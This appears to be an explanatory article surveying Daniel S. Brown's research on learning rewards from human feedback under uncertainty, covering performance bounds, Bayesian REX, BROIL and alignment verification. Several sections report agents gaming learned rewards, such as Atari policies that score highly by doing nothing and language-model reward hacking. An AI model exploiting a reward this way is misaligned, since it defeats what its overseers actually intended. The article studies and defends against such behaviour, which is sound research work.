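# Daniel S. Brown's research on safe and uncertainty-aware reward learning

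## What Brown argues and the ideas it rests on

Daniel S. Brown is a computer scientist at the University of Utah who studies how robots and other AI systems can learn what people want, and how people could check that the systems have learned it correctly. Much of his work addresses the problem that people usually give a learner only a little evidence of what they want, and that this evidence tends to fit more than one goal.

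A single demonstration can fit several goals. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) describes a person who teaches a robot by placing a vase in the centre of a table once. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup that happened to be there. While the table stays the same, repeating the placement satisfies all three goals, but if somebody moves the cup, the robot has to choose between them. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reported the same ambiguity with a physical robot, which watched someone lay a fork to the left of a plate and could not at first tell whether forks go to the left of plates or on that spot on the table.

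### Learning a reward from behaviour

A reward function scores what an agent does, and the agent tries to maximise that score. A policy determines which action the agent takes in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and the agent searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that earns a high total. This works well for a game with a score, but less well when the reward is hard to specify. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) gives good driving and the way someone likes their bed made in the morning as examples of rewards that even experts struggle to write down. Demonstrating the behaviour is often much easier than writing a reward function for it.

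A robot can imitate a person's demonstrations directly by learning which action the person took in each situation, which researchers call behavioural cloning. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then looks for a policy that does well under that reward. Brown sums up the difference as "how" against "why" in his lecture slides, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning*. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), he argues that a policy learned without the "why" may fail in new situations, which can be dangerous where the stakes are high.

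However, behaviour does not determine the reward behind it. In the lecture slides' toy navigation task, a reward of +1 for one kind of place and −1 for another explains the demonstrated route. So do +10 and −10, the same pair with a penalty of 1 everywhere else, and a reward of zero for everything. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying every reward by ten changes no decision. But it matters in the vase example, where the candidate rewards lead to different placements.

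People can also teach through pairwise preferences. The learner shows two trajectories, each a record of what an agent did from start to finish, and the person picks the better one. The person only has to recognise good behaviour, not produce it, so the learner can in principle outperform anyone who demonstrated the task.

### The shared mathematics

Most of Brown's methods begin by describing each situation s with a list of numbers, its features φ(s), and writing the reward as a weighted sum of them:

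R(s) = w·φ(s)

The weights w express how much the person cares about each feature. Adding up the features along a trajectory A, usually with a discount that makes later steps count for less, gives a total Φ(A), and the return of the trajectory is then w·Φ(A). If the person prefers A to B, the weights must satisfy

w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0

Each such inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half and rules out one side. The remaining weights form the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the feedback so far. Demonstrations give inequalities of the same form, because the action the person chose must do at least as well as each action they passed over.

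Suppose each placement of the vase has two features, closeness to the centre of the table and closeness to the cup, both running from 0 to 1. Only the final placement counts, so Φ is the pair of feature values for that placement. The overall scale of the weights doesn't matter, so they can be scaled to make their absolute values add up to 1. Three answers from the person then narrow the candidates as follows.

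| Preferred placement | Rejected placement | Inequality | Share of candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, beside the cup (1, 1) | Edge, far from the cup (0, 0) | w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 | 1/2 |
| Centre, far from the cup (1, 0) | Edge, beside the cup (0, 1) | w₁ ≥ w₂ | 1/4 |
| Halfway out, beside the cup (0.5, 1) | Centre, far from the cup (1, 0) | w₂ ≥ 0.5w₁ | 1/24 |

The first answer gives roughly the same information as the original demonstration. It is consistent with both simple explanations, that only the centre matters, with weights (1, 0), and that only the cup matters, with weights (0, 1). The next answer rules out the cup-only reward. The last answer also rules out the centre-only reward, because someone who cared only about the centre would not have moved the vase halfway out. This leaves a short range of weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.67, 0.33).

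Even that range doesn't always settle which spot the robot should choose. Imagine a new table with two free spots, the first with features (0.6, 0.6) and the second with features (1, 0). The first is worth 0.6 under every surviving reward, while the second is worth anything from 0.5 to 0.67. Policy loss is the return lost by following a given policy instead of the best policy under the human's true reward. Here it can reach 0.1 if the robot takes the second spot, but only about 0.07 if it takes the first. The robot can calculate both figures without knowing which surviving reward is the true one.

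The calculation depends on the features. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) say their biggest assumption is that the reward is a linear combination of features that the human and robot share. They point out that linearity is less restrictive than it sounds, since the features can themselves be complicated functions learned by a neural network. It is harder to ensure that the human and robot share the same features. If the person also cares whether the vase blocks the view across the table, and no feature records that, the procedure above will still return a range of weights, but all of them will be wrong.

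Strict inequalities also assume that people never slip. Had the person given the opposite answer to the second question on another day, the two answers together would force w₁ = w₂ exactly, and a few more contradictions could leave only weights of zero, under which every behaviour is equally good. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of noisy comparisons:

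P(A preferred to B | w) = exp(β w·Φ(A)) / [exp(β w·Φ(A)) + exp(β w·Φ(B))]

The number β stands for confidence in the person's answers. At β = 0 each answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the person almost always picks the trajectory with the higher return. Bayes' rule then turns the answers into a posterior over rewards, the probability given to each candidate reward function after seeing the human's feedback:

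P(w | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w)

Suppose two candidates, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), start with equal probability, and the person's second answer favours the centre over the cup. With β = 5, the model predicts that answer 73% of the time under the first candidate and 5% under the second, so the posterior puts 94% on the first. With β = 1, the predictions are 55% and 35%, and the posterior puts only 61% on the first. The strict inequality would have ruled out the second, cup-heavy candidate. The posterior retains it, but with a weight that depends heavily on β, which somebody had to choose or estimate.

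The same formula applies to other kinds of feedback if one changes the set of options the person chooses from. Brown treats a comparison as a choice between two trajectories, a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories, and an emergency stop as a choice of where to cut the current trajectory short. He can therefore discuss learning from human feedback in general, although most of his own results concern demonstrations and preferences.

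### Brown's position

Brown developed these ideas at three universities. He completed his doctorate under Scott Niekum at the University of Texas at Austin in 2020, then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Anca Dragan and Ken Goldberg at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2022 he has been at the University of Utah, where he leads the Aligned, Robust, and Interactive Autonomy Lab. Many of the risk measures in his dissertation come from financial risk analysis, the subject of his undergraduate thesis.

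Brown starts from the claim that ambiguity in human feedback is normal, and that a learner should represent it instead of settling on a single best guess. He therefore wants the learner to maintain uncertainty over what the person intends, optimise its behaviour to hold up under that uncertainty, and query people to reduce it. In the vase example, the learner would keep the whole range of weights that the feedback hasn't ruled out, prefer the compromise spot if it had to decide immediately, and ask another question if it could wait.

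Brown also takes an unusual view of robustness. In *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust AI Systems*, a research statement from his Berkeley years, he calls human input "an extremely valuable and even critical component of robustness", whereas engineers often build robust systems by making them resistant to human input or independent of it. He argues that the user ultimately determines what counts as robust. A robot that places the vase in the exact centre despite bumps, poor lighting and a wobbling table has not succeeded if its owner wanted the vase by the cup. Brown acknowledges that relying on human input has drawbacks, because people are inconsistent and every question interrupts somebody.

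In his dissertation, Brown defines a safe algorithm as one that provides "a measure of confidence in the correctness of the output". By this definition, an algorithm that produces a poor policy can still be safe if it reports low confidence in that policy. Protection then depends on how people respond to the report, for instance by not using the robot or by giving it more demonstrations.

Much of this follows a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. His essay *If We Succeed* (2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people specify a fixed objective and a machine optimises it. Russell calls this model a mistake, because outside artificial settings such as board games, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly. He argues that machines should instead pursue our actual objectives. Those objectives are in us, so a machine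 has to begin uncertain about them and treat human behaviour as evidence. Brown cites the essay when he argues that designers should give AI systems the objective of optimising ours, rather than try to write down a fixed objective by hand.

One of Russell's examples shows why uncertainty might make a machine easier to control. In Quanta Magazine's account, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for its user. It estimates the room's value to her at between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If it asks first, she can refuse whenever the value is negative, so the expected value rises above +10 (to +18 if every value in the range is equally likely). A robot that was already certain of her answer would gain nothing by asking. The argument assumes that the user knows what she wants and answers correctly, and that asking has no downside.

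Brown puts more emphasis than Russell on uncertainty that the robot has no chance to resolve by asking. Russell observes that when no further evidence about the objective can arrive, a machine may simply maximise the average of the candidate objectives, so its uncertainty no longer matters. Brown considers the averaging itself a hazard, because a policy with a good average can still be catastrophic under some of the rewards that the evidence allows.

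Both depend on a model of how people err. Russell describes a machine that watches a game of chess, assumes perfect play, and infers that the loser wanted to lose. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this error when mistakes are occasional and random, but it cannot distinguish a mistake that a person makes every time from a different preference.

### Verification as a second strand

A learner can follow all of this advice and still end up with the wrong reward. Brown and colleagues note that research on value alignment, including the cooperative games that Russell helped to develop, mostly aims for a learner that eventually converges on the person's values, and provides no way to check whether it has done so. They propose a kind of "driver's test" for AI systems. Brown builds on this idea in his Berkeley research statement, where he concedes that probabilistic bounds can be hard to interpret and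 plans tools to help people verify whether a black-box system is aligned with their intent.

Two grants support it directly. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $140,000 to the University of Utah for research led by Brown on ways to verify how far an AI system is aligned with human values; Brown dates the award to 2023–2024. A larger grant of $439,425 from the US National Science Foundation runs from 2024 to 2027. In slides on that project, Brown, in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, lists three research goals:

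- "Probabilistic performance bounds when learning rewards from any type of human feedback"
- "Unit Tests for Reward and Policy Alignment"
- "Robust Policy Optimization Under Reward Uncertainty"

The term "unit test" comes from software engineering, where it means a small automatic check on one piece of a program. In alignment, it suggests short checks on a reward function or a policy that a developer could run before anyone relies on the system. The grant is part of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme the National Science Foundation runs with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The foundation asks for safety "with high levels of confidence" but concedes that verifying safety guarantees for all possible inputs may be impossible.

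## How a learner can bound its own possible loss

Brown began working on the first of those goals, a probabilistic bound on performance, as a doctoral student. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from human demonstrations to lift patients from their beds. Before relying on the robot, people would want a bound on its policy loss. Nobody can calculate that loss directly, because it depends on the demonstrator's true reward, which the robot never observes. Their method, presented in February 2018, instead calculates the loss under many rewards that are plausible given the demonstrations.

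### From sampled rewards to a bound

The method starts with a set of demonstrations and a policy to evaluate. The policy can come from anywhere, including an engineer who wrote it by hand. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior over rewards, scaling each set of weights so that the absolute values add up to 1.
2. For each sampled reward, find the best policy under that reward and subtract the return of the evaluated policy from the return of the best one.
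3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Read off the loss slightly above the chosen quantile, far enough up to allow for chance in the sampling.

The first step scales the rewards because multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies the loss by ten, so a bound on the loss would be meaningless without a fixed scale.

The result involves two probabilities. The risk level, α, is the share of the posterior that the value at risk covers. At α = 0.95, the policy's loss is no greater than the value at risk under 95% of the plausible rewards, weighted by their probability. The confidence, 1 − δ, is the chance that the number from step 4 is at least as large as the true value at risk. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of the value at risk more precise, but the loss may still be much larger under the other 5% of the posterior.

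Suppose the robot has 100 independent samples and wants to bound the 95% value at risk. The obvious estimate is the 95th smallest loss, but that number is too low about 62% of the time. Each sampled loss has a 95% chance of falling below the true value at risk, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. The chance that the j-th smallest loss is a valid upper bound is therefore

P(value at risk ≤ j-th smallest loss) = Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to j − 1

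The 99th smallest loss is too low only if at least 99 of the 100 samples fall below the true value, which happens 3.7% of the time, so it is an upper bound with 96.3% confidence. The 98th smallest would give only 88.2% confidence. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest loss would not give 95% confidence.

This arithmetic assumes independent samples, but Brown and Niekum draw theirs from a Markov chain. The chain reaches each candidate reward by a small step from the previous one, so neighbouring samples resemble each other. A hundred of them provide less information than a hundred independent samples, and the real confidence may be lower than the stated figure. Brown and Niekum ran the chain for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th after that, which left about 495 samples. Keeping only every 20th sample weakens the correlation but does not necessarily remove it.

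### Grids and driving

Brown and Niekum first tested the bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids, where the robot had to infer the penalty for crossing each of eight kinds of terrain. Since they had generated the true rewards, they could check whether the bound exceeded the true loss. The bound on the 95% value at risk did so in 98% of cases. It averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine.

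They compared this with an earlier bound by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, which is based on how many demonstrations it takes to estimate the demonstrator's average behaviour accurately. The earlier bound was 142.6 after one demonstration and 47.5 after nine. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that the new method reached with one.

However, the earlier bound is a weak baseline. No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, because the rewards of any two cells differ by at most 1 and the discount factor of 0.9 limits the total to ten times that. The earlier bound is therefore not useful until the learner has about 200 demonstrations. In their 2018 slides of the same title, Brown and Niekum call such bounds "extremely loose in practice". But the earlier bound needs no prior over rewards and no model of human error, and the new method gains much of its efficiency by assuming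 both. A simpler baseline, the largest difference between how often the demonstrator and the policy encounter any one feature, was often about four times looser than the new bound.

The driving experiment tested whether the bound could rank policies. Brown and Niekum gave the learner one demonstration of 100 steps, in which a simulated car changed lanes at random but never hit anything. They then evaluated three policies, averaging over 20 runs.

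| Policy | Collisions | Bound on 95% value at risk | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe driver worst because that driver stays in the right lane and the demonstrator did not. Collisions are rare compared with time spent in a lane, so they hardly affect the comparison. The new method gives more weight to rewards that explain the demonstrator's choices, so rewards that ignore collisions get less weight because they explain those choices badly.

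### Scaling up to Atari games

The method has to find the best policy for every candidate reward, which is quick in a small grid but not in a video game. Brown and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a single sample for an Atari game would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor. Their alternative, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from preferences between demonstrations, so it can test a candidate reward without finding the best policy under it.

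Bayesian REX builds on two methods from 2019 that Brown also covers in his dissertation. Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) trains a neural network to give higher returns to demonstrations that somebody ranked higher. An agent that optimises the learned reward can outperform the demonstrator, and did so in seven of eight Atari games. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) produces the rankings automatically. It imitates the demonstrator, adds more and more random actions to the imitation, and assumes the noisier versions are worse. Both methods produce a single reward function, and neither measures how uncertain that reward is.

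Bayesian REX first trains a network to summarise the game screen in 64 features. Besides predicting the rankings, the network learns to reconstruct the screen, predict what comes next, identify which action the player took, and estimate how much time separates two moments. These extra tasks make the network less likely to keep only the features that happen to explain a handful of rankings. The method then freezes the network and samples only the final weights, using the Bradley-Terry model to score them against the rankings. Because the features no longer change, the computer adds them up once per demonstration, and each new set of weights requires only a few multiplications. With 12 demonstrations (66 pairs), a laptop generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

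Evaluating a policy also takes little computation. Brown and colleagues ran each policy 100 times, averaged its feature totals and multiplied them by every sampled set of weights. They used the 5th percentile of the resulting returns as a lower bound. They bounded the return rather than the policy loss because calculating the loss would again require finding the best policy under every sampled reward. A user can therefore compare policies but cannot tell how far the best of them falls short of the best possible return.

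Agents trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games that Brown and colleagues tested. In Breakout, the agent scored 391 on average, compared with 32 for the best demonstration.

### Catching policies that exploit the reward

Brown and colleagues noticed that better players also survived longer, and suspected that the learned reward functions rewarded survival itself. To test this, they evaluated a policy that does nothing, which in some games can keep playing almost indefinitely without scoring. The table compares this policy with the best of four partly trained players in three games.

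| Game | Policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained player | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Trained player | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

Choosing a policy by its average alone would favour doing nothing in all three games. The 5th percentile ranks doing nothing clearly below playing in Beam Rider, because some plausible rewards penalise the idle policy heavily. It does the same in Breakout, but by a much smaller margin. The bound fails in Seaquest, where it still ranks doing nothing far above playing.

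To correct the Seaquest result, Brown and colleagues added one ranked demonstration of doing nothing, then sampled again. This lowered the 5th percentile to −578.2, but the correction works only if somebody has already recognised the policy as bad.

The bound can also be low for a good policy. One Breakout agent scored 401 but had a 5th percentile of −370.2, much lower than that of an agent that did nothing. Brown and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations, which never reached the upper bricks, could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower ones. After they ranked one of this agent's games above the original demonstrations and one idle game below them, the agent's 5th percentile rose to 289.1. A low bound is therefore better evidence that a policy is unfamiliar than that it is bad, so a person still has to look at what the policy does.

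Other ways of estimating uncertainty had different weaknesses. An ensemble of five separately trained networks gave a very low bound to doing nothing in Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed, but ranked three better players below the weakest one. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to imitate an ensemble, rated doing nothing above every other policy in both Breakout and Seaquest.

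### Knowing when to stop asking

A robot can also use the bound to decide when it has seen enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published at a robotics conference in 2024, propose that it should stop requesting demonstrations once the bound falls below a threshold chosen by the user. To make the threshold easier to interpret, they divide the policy loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

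normalised loss = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

Each V is an expected return under the same reward. A loss of 0 means that the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means that it does no better than a random policy. After each demonstration, the robot updates its posterior, adopts the best policy for the most probable reward, and recalculates the bound on the 95% value at risk. With a threshold of 0.3, it stops when it is confident that, under 95% of the posterior, its policy loses at most 30% of the gap between the random policy and the best one.

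Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in four simulated tasks: a grid, a driving task, a moon landing and a robot task with lava to avoid. The first simpler rule stopped when the policy had not changed for several demonstrations. The second held some demonstrations back and stopped when the policy reproduced them. The new rule identified good stopping points significantly more accurately than the first, since a policy can remain unchanged because recent demonstrations were redundant. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the second, but it needed fewer demonstrations. In the grid and driving tasks, the first rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the new rule but made more mistakes.

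Eleven participants then taught the grid and driving tasks without knowing which rule was in use. With the new rule, they gave demonstrations in 22% of the grid's states, compared with 45% and 64% for the alternatives. In the driving task, the figures were 25%, 69% and 60%. Participants also rated the policies learned under the new rule slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the rule saves effort than that people prefer the result.

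The robot checks its bound after every demonstration and stops the first time the bound passes, so it has several chances to stop because of an unlucky set of samples. The reported confidence level does not account for these repeated checks. The robot also has to rerun the Markov chain for each check, which Trinh and colleagues acknowledge is slow.

### What the guarantee depends on

All of these bounds are calculated from the posterior, so they describe the true loss only if the posterior gives reasonable weight to the true reward. That requires suitable features, a suitable prior and a realistic model of human error. Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only under such assumptions, and they leave detecting missing relevant features to future work.

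The grid experiments could not test what happens when the learner's assumptions are wrong, because Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution that the learner used as its prior and used a planning algorithm to supply optimal demonstrations. The 98% success rate shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. If a person cares about something the features leave out, a policy with a bound close to zero could still serve that person badly, and further demonstrations might only make the robot more confident.

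The prior can also cause problems. In the Atari work, Brown and colleagues allowed only rewards that gave the lowest-ranked demonstration a non-negative return, to make the rewards easier to optimise. This restriction may have helped make mere survival look valuable.

The model of human error has received the most attention. Brown and Niekum repeated their grid experiment with a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. The bound remained highly accurate when they set β, the learner's confidence in the demonstrator, between 1 and 10. At β = 50, the bound often fell below the true loss because the learner treated mistakes as deliberate choices.

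Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), including Brown, explain in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* why overestimating a person's rationality level, β, does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks an option worth 1 less than the best one under their true reward. The model gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β) under the true reward, which is 37% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5. A learner with a high β may therefore nearly rule out the true reward after one mistake. If β is too low, the learner stays uncertain for longer, but even perfect answers never make the true reward less likely than another. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that designers who cannot estimate β well should err on the low side.

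They suggest that designers would do even better to measure β. They had simulated people act on a reward the learner already knew, estimated β from their behavior, and used that estimate to infer an unknown reward. When the simulated people were very noisy, this worked much better than the usual default of β = 1. It also helped with some systematic errors, such as caring too little about the future. In a study with seven human participants, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which participants gave using controls made slippery on purpose. It made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly.

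The best kind of feedback also depended on β. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when people made many mistakes, because there are so many ways to get a demonstration wrong.

Measuring β answers only part of the objection. Fitting it did not help with simulated people who were too optimistic about how their actions would turn out. A lower β makes the robot slower to mistake such a repeated error for a preference, but it will still make that mistake after enough similar demonstrations, and its bound will shrink as it becomes more certain. Calibration also requires people to pursue an assigned goal, which Ghosal and colleagues accept may be difficult outside the laboratory.

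### Uncertainty in language-model rewards

Similar questions now arise for large language models. Developers commonly train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *RewardUQ* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four ways of estimating the uncertainty in these scores. Like Bayesian REX, one takes features from a frozen network and estimates a distribution over the final layer's weights, but it uses a Gaussian approximation instead of a Markov chain. Two others use ensembles, and the fourth uses dropout.

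The researchers trained the reward models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested them on a separate benchmark. They counted a judgement as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two answers did not overlap. They ranked methods higher for being confident when right and lower for being confident when wrong.

The Bayesian final layer did best in most settings, but the choice of method mattered less than the size of the underlying model and its earlier training. The Bayesian final layer also depended heavily on its frozen features. It did well when they came from a model already trained to judge answers, but did worse than methods that adjusted the whole network when they came from a general-purpose language model. This is consistent with the Atari work, where the bounds also relied on features that the sampler could not change.

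In the two models the researchers examined most closely, the predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average. The error in the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01, but that measure counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would also score well. Larger models brought diminishing gains in the overall ranking, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

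*RewardUQ* deliberately does not train a language model against the reward. Such training can push a model towards answers unlike any in the test set, much as doing nothing for 99,994 steps in Seaquest was unlike the demonstrations. Uncertainty estimates that are accurate for ordinary pairs of answers may be badly wrong for these unusual answers, so they may not reveal reward misidentification, in which a reward predicts people's preferences well but produces bad behaviour when an agent optimises it.

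## Acting cautiously and asking for more human input

A bound on the loss lets people compare policies, but they still need a way to find a good one. Bayesian methods usually optimise the average of the plausible rewards, which Brown considers hazardous. A robot can instead optimise for the worst plausible reward, but it may then avoid every unfamiliar patch of floor in case it is dangerous. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) proposes a method between these two, called BROIL.

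### Trading average return against the worst cases

BROIL looks for the policy that maximises

λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk)

The expected return is an average over the whole posterior, while the conditional value at risk averages only the worst part of it, such as the worst 5%. The weight λ sets the balance between the two, from only the conditional value at risk at λ = 0 to only the expected return at λ = 1.

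Suppose a robot is choosing between a shortcut and a detour, and two hypotheses about the reward remain, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1.

| Route | Return under A | Return under B | Expected return | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −50 | 4 | −50 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The shortcut has the better expected return. Its BROIL score is 4λ − 50(1 − λ), or 54λ − 50, while the detour always scores 3. The shortcut therefore scores higher only if λ exceeds 53/54, about 0.98. Widening the tail to the worst 50% includes some of the good outcomes under A, which raises the shortcut's tail average to −2. The shortcut then scores higher once λ exceeds 5/6.

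Value at risk, the measure used in Brown's earlier bounds, would not reflect the danger here. The shortcut returns at least 10 with probability 0.9, so its value at risk at the 90% level is 10, and would still be 10 if the return under B fell to −5,000. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also computationally intractable in general, whereas conditional value at risk is much easier to optimise.

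In small problems, BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming. It describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The return under any reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The frequencies also have to be consistent, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. The tail average fits into the same program through a standard formula:

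CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − return)] / (1 − α) }

Here α is the share of the posterior outside the tail, and the best σ is roughly where the tail begins. Brown and colleagues solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to sample the rewards.

A linear program needs a list of every state and a model of what each action does. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with PG-BROIL, which improves a policy by trial and error. In each round, the agent runs its current policy, scores the resulting trajectories under every sampled reward, and works out which rewards fall in the tail. It then adjusts the policy, giving each reward a weight of

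P(reward) × [λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if the reward is in the tail, or λ if it is not]

In the route example, suppose the current policy takes the shortcut, λ is 0.5 and the tail is the worst 10%. Hypothesis B gets a weight of 0.1 × (0.5 + 5) = 0.55 and hypothesis A gets 0.45. More than half of the update therefore goes towards doing better under a hypothesis that is only 10% likely. Scoring each trajectory many times requires extra computation but no extra experience for the agent.

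### What caution gained in experiments

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement is expensive, while leaving an old machine alone is usually cheap but occasionally ruinous. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and defined the tail as the worst 1%, about 20 of them. The best policy never replaced anything at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in the tail.

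Their other test was a grid of white and red cells, with one demonstration that crossed only white ones. The cautious policy (λ = 0) depended on how they measured performance. When they used the plain return, even this policy crossed a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the longer route around it crossed more of them. When they measured the return relative to the demonstrator's, the policy avoided red cells altogether, because the demonstrator had never taken that risk. Both versions beat a worst-case method and a risk-neutral one, but the comparison used the same posterior that BROIL had optimised, not a separate true reward.

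Javed and colleagues compared policies by their performance on the intended task. In TrashBot, a simulated robot learned from three pairwise preferences to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. In Reacher, a robot arm learned from five preferences to reach a target, but no demonstration entered one region of the table, so the arm had no evidence of whether that region was good or bad. The results table compares PG-BROIL with agents that optimised the single best-fitting reward or the average of the posterior.

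| Task | Measure | Best-fitting reward | Average reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | Pieces collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot | Steps in grey border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher | Steps at target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reacher | Steps in unknown region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The last two columns use the same method to infer the posterior, so the difference between them comes mainly from the objective. In TrashBot, the preferred demonstrations also spent more time in the white area, and the average reward gave about as much weight to being there as to collecting rubbish. An agent could therefore score well by doing little. Many individual rewards in the posterior penalised the white area, so a policy that also had to do well under those rewards had to collect rubbish. In Reacher, the difference at the target is small compared with the variation between episodes,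 and the clearer gain is in avoiding the unknown region. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more hits than it received, while no other method had a margin above 1.7.

### The cost of caution and the choice of λ

These results depend on a good choice of λ. Javed and colleagues used 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for Reacher and 0.3 for Boxing, and for TrashBot and Boxing they reported the value that worked best. A user who doesn't know the true reward cannot choose λ that way. Very low values also made training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2 on both expected return and the tail, even though it was meant to optimise only the tail.

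Brown and colleagues let the user's tolerance for risk determine λ. They argue that a self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, while a robot vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. They also warn that a car designed only to avoid unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway. A designer can compute policies for several values of λ, compare their expected returns and tail risks, and pick an acceptable trade-off without knowing the true reward. This doesn't settle whose tolerance should count, since a car's owner gets most of the benefit of a faster journey but pedestrians share the risk.

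Like the earlier bounds, BROIL does not protect against a reward that the posterior leaves out, whatever the value of λ. Brown and colleagues write that it "does not guarantee safety".

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Work outside Brown's group supports the idea that uncertainty has to affect what an agent optimises. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

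J = μ / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)]

Here μ is the average value that an ensemble of learners gives the action, σ_m is the disagreement among the learners, and σ_h is the disagreement among people who rated the action. The parameters α and β weight the two kinds of disagreement, and a higher λ means more caution.

Singha tested the method in small grids where a trap square offered an attractive reward but was bad under the true objective. An ordinary learner entered the trap 16.2 times per episode late in training. Estimating both kinds of uncertainty without using them in the score reduced the number of entries only to 13.5. Discounting by the ensemble's disagreement alone lowered it to 4, and discounting by both kinds of uncertainty lowered it to nearly zero.

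This is good evidence that measuring uncertainty achieves little by itself, but the test favoured the method. Singha simulated the three human raters and designed them to disagree about the traps, so the uncertainty signal marked the squares to avoid. In a larger grid, the method cut trap visits by 93.6%, while the reward the agent observed fell from about 166 to 1.2. Much of that lost reward came from the traps, so the drop overstates how much the agent really lost by being cautious. However, in the smaller grid the agent's true return was still −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary learner. Singha also reports that the gap between observed and true return shrank from 77.6 to 3.2, but the average returns in the same table imply a gap of 13.1.

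The formula also penalizes variation in returns whether they are higher or lower than expected. A third route that returned 3 under A and 63 under B would never be worse than the detour, and BROIL would never rank it lower. Its expected return would be 9 and its standard deviation 18, so with λ = 1 and the weight of 0.5 that Singha used, it would score 0.9, below the detour's 3. When μ is negative, uncertainty raises an action's score, because dividing a negative number by a larger number brings it closer to zero.

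### Asking where the possible loss is greatest

A robot can sometimes avoid the trade-off by asking. If it learned for certain whether A or B was true, it would take the shortcut under A and the detour under B, for an expected return of 9.3. Its best expected return without asking is 4, so an answer can raise that return by up to 5.3.

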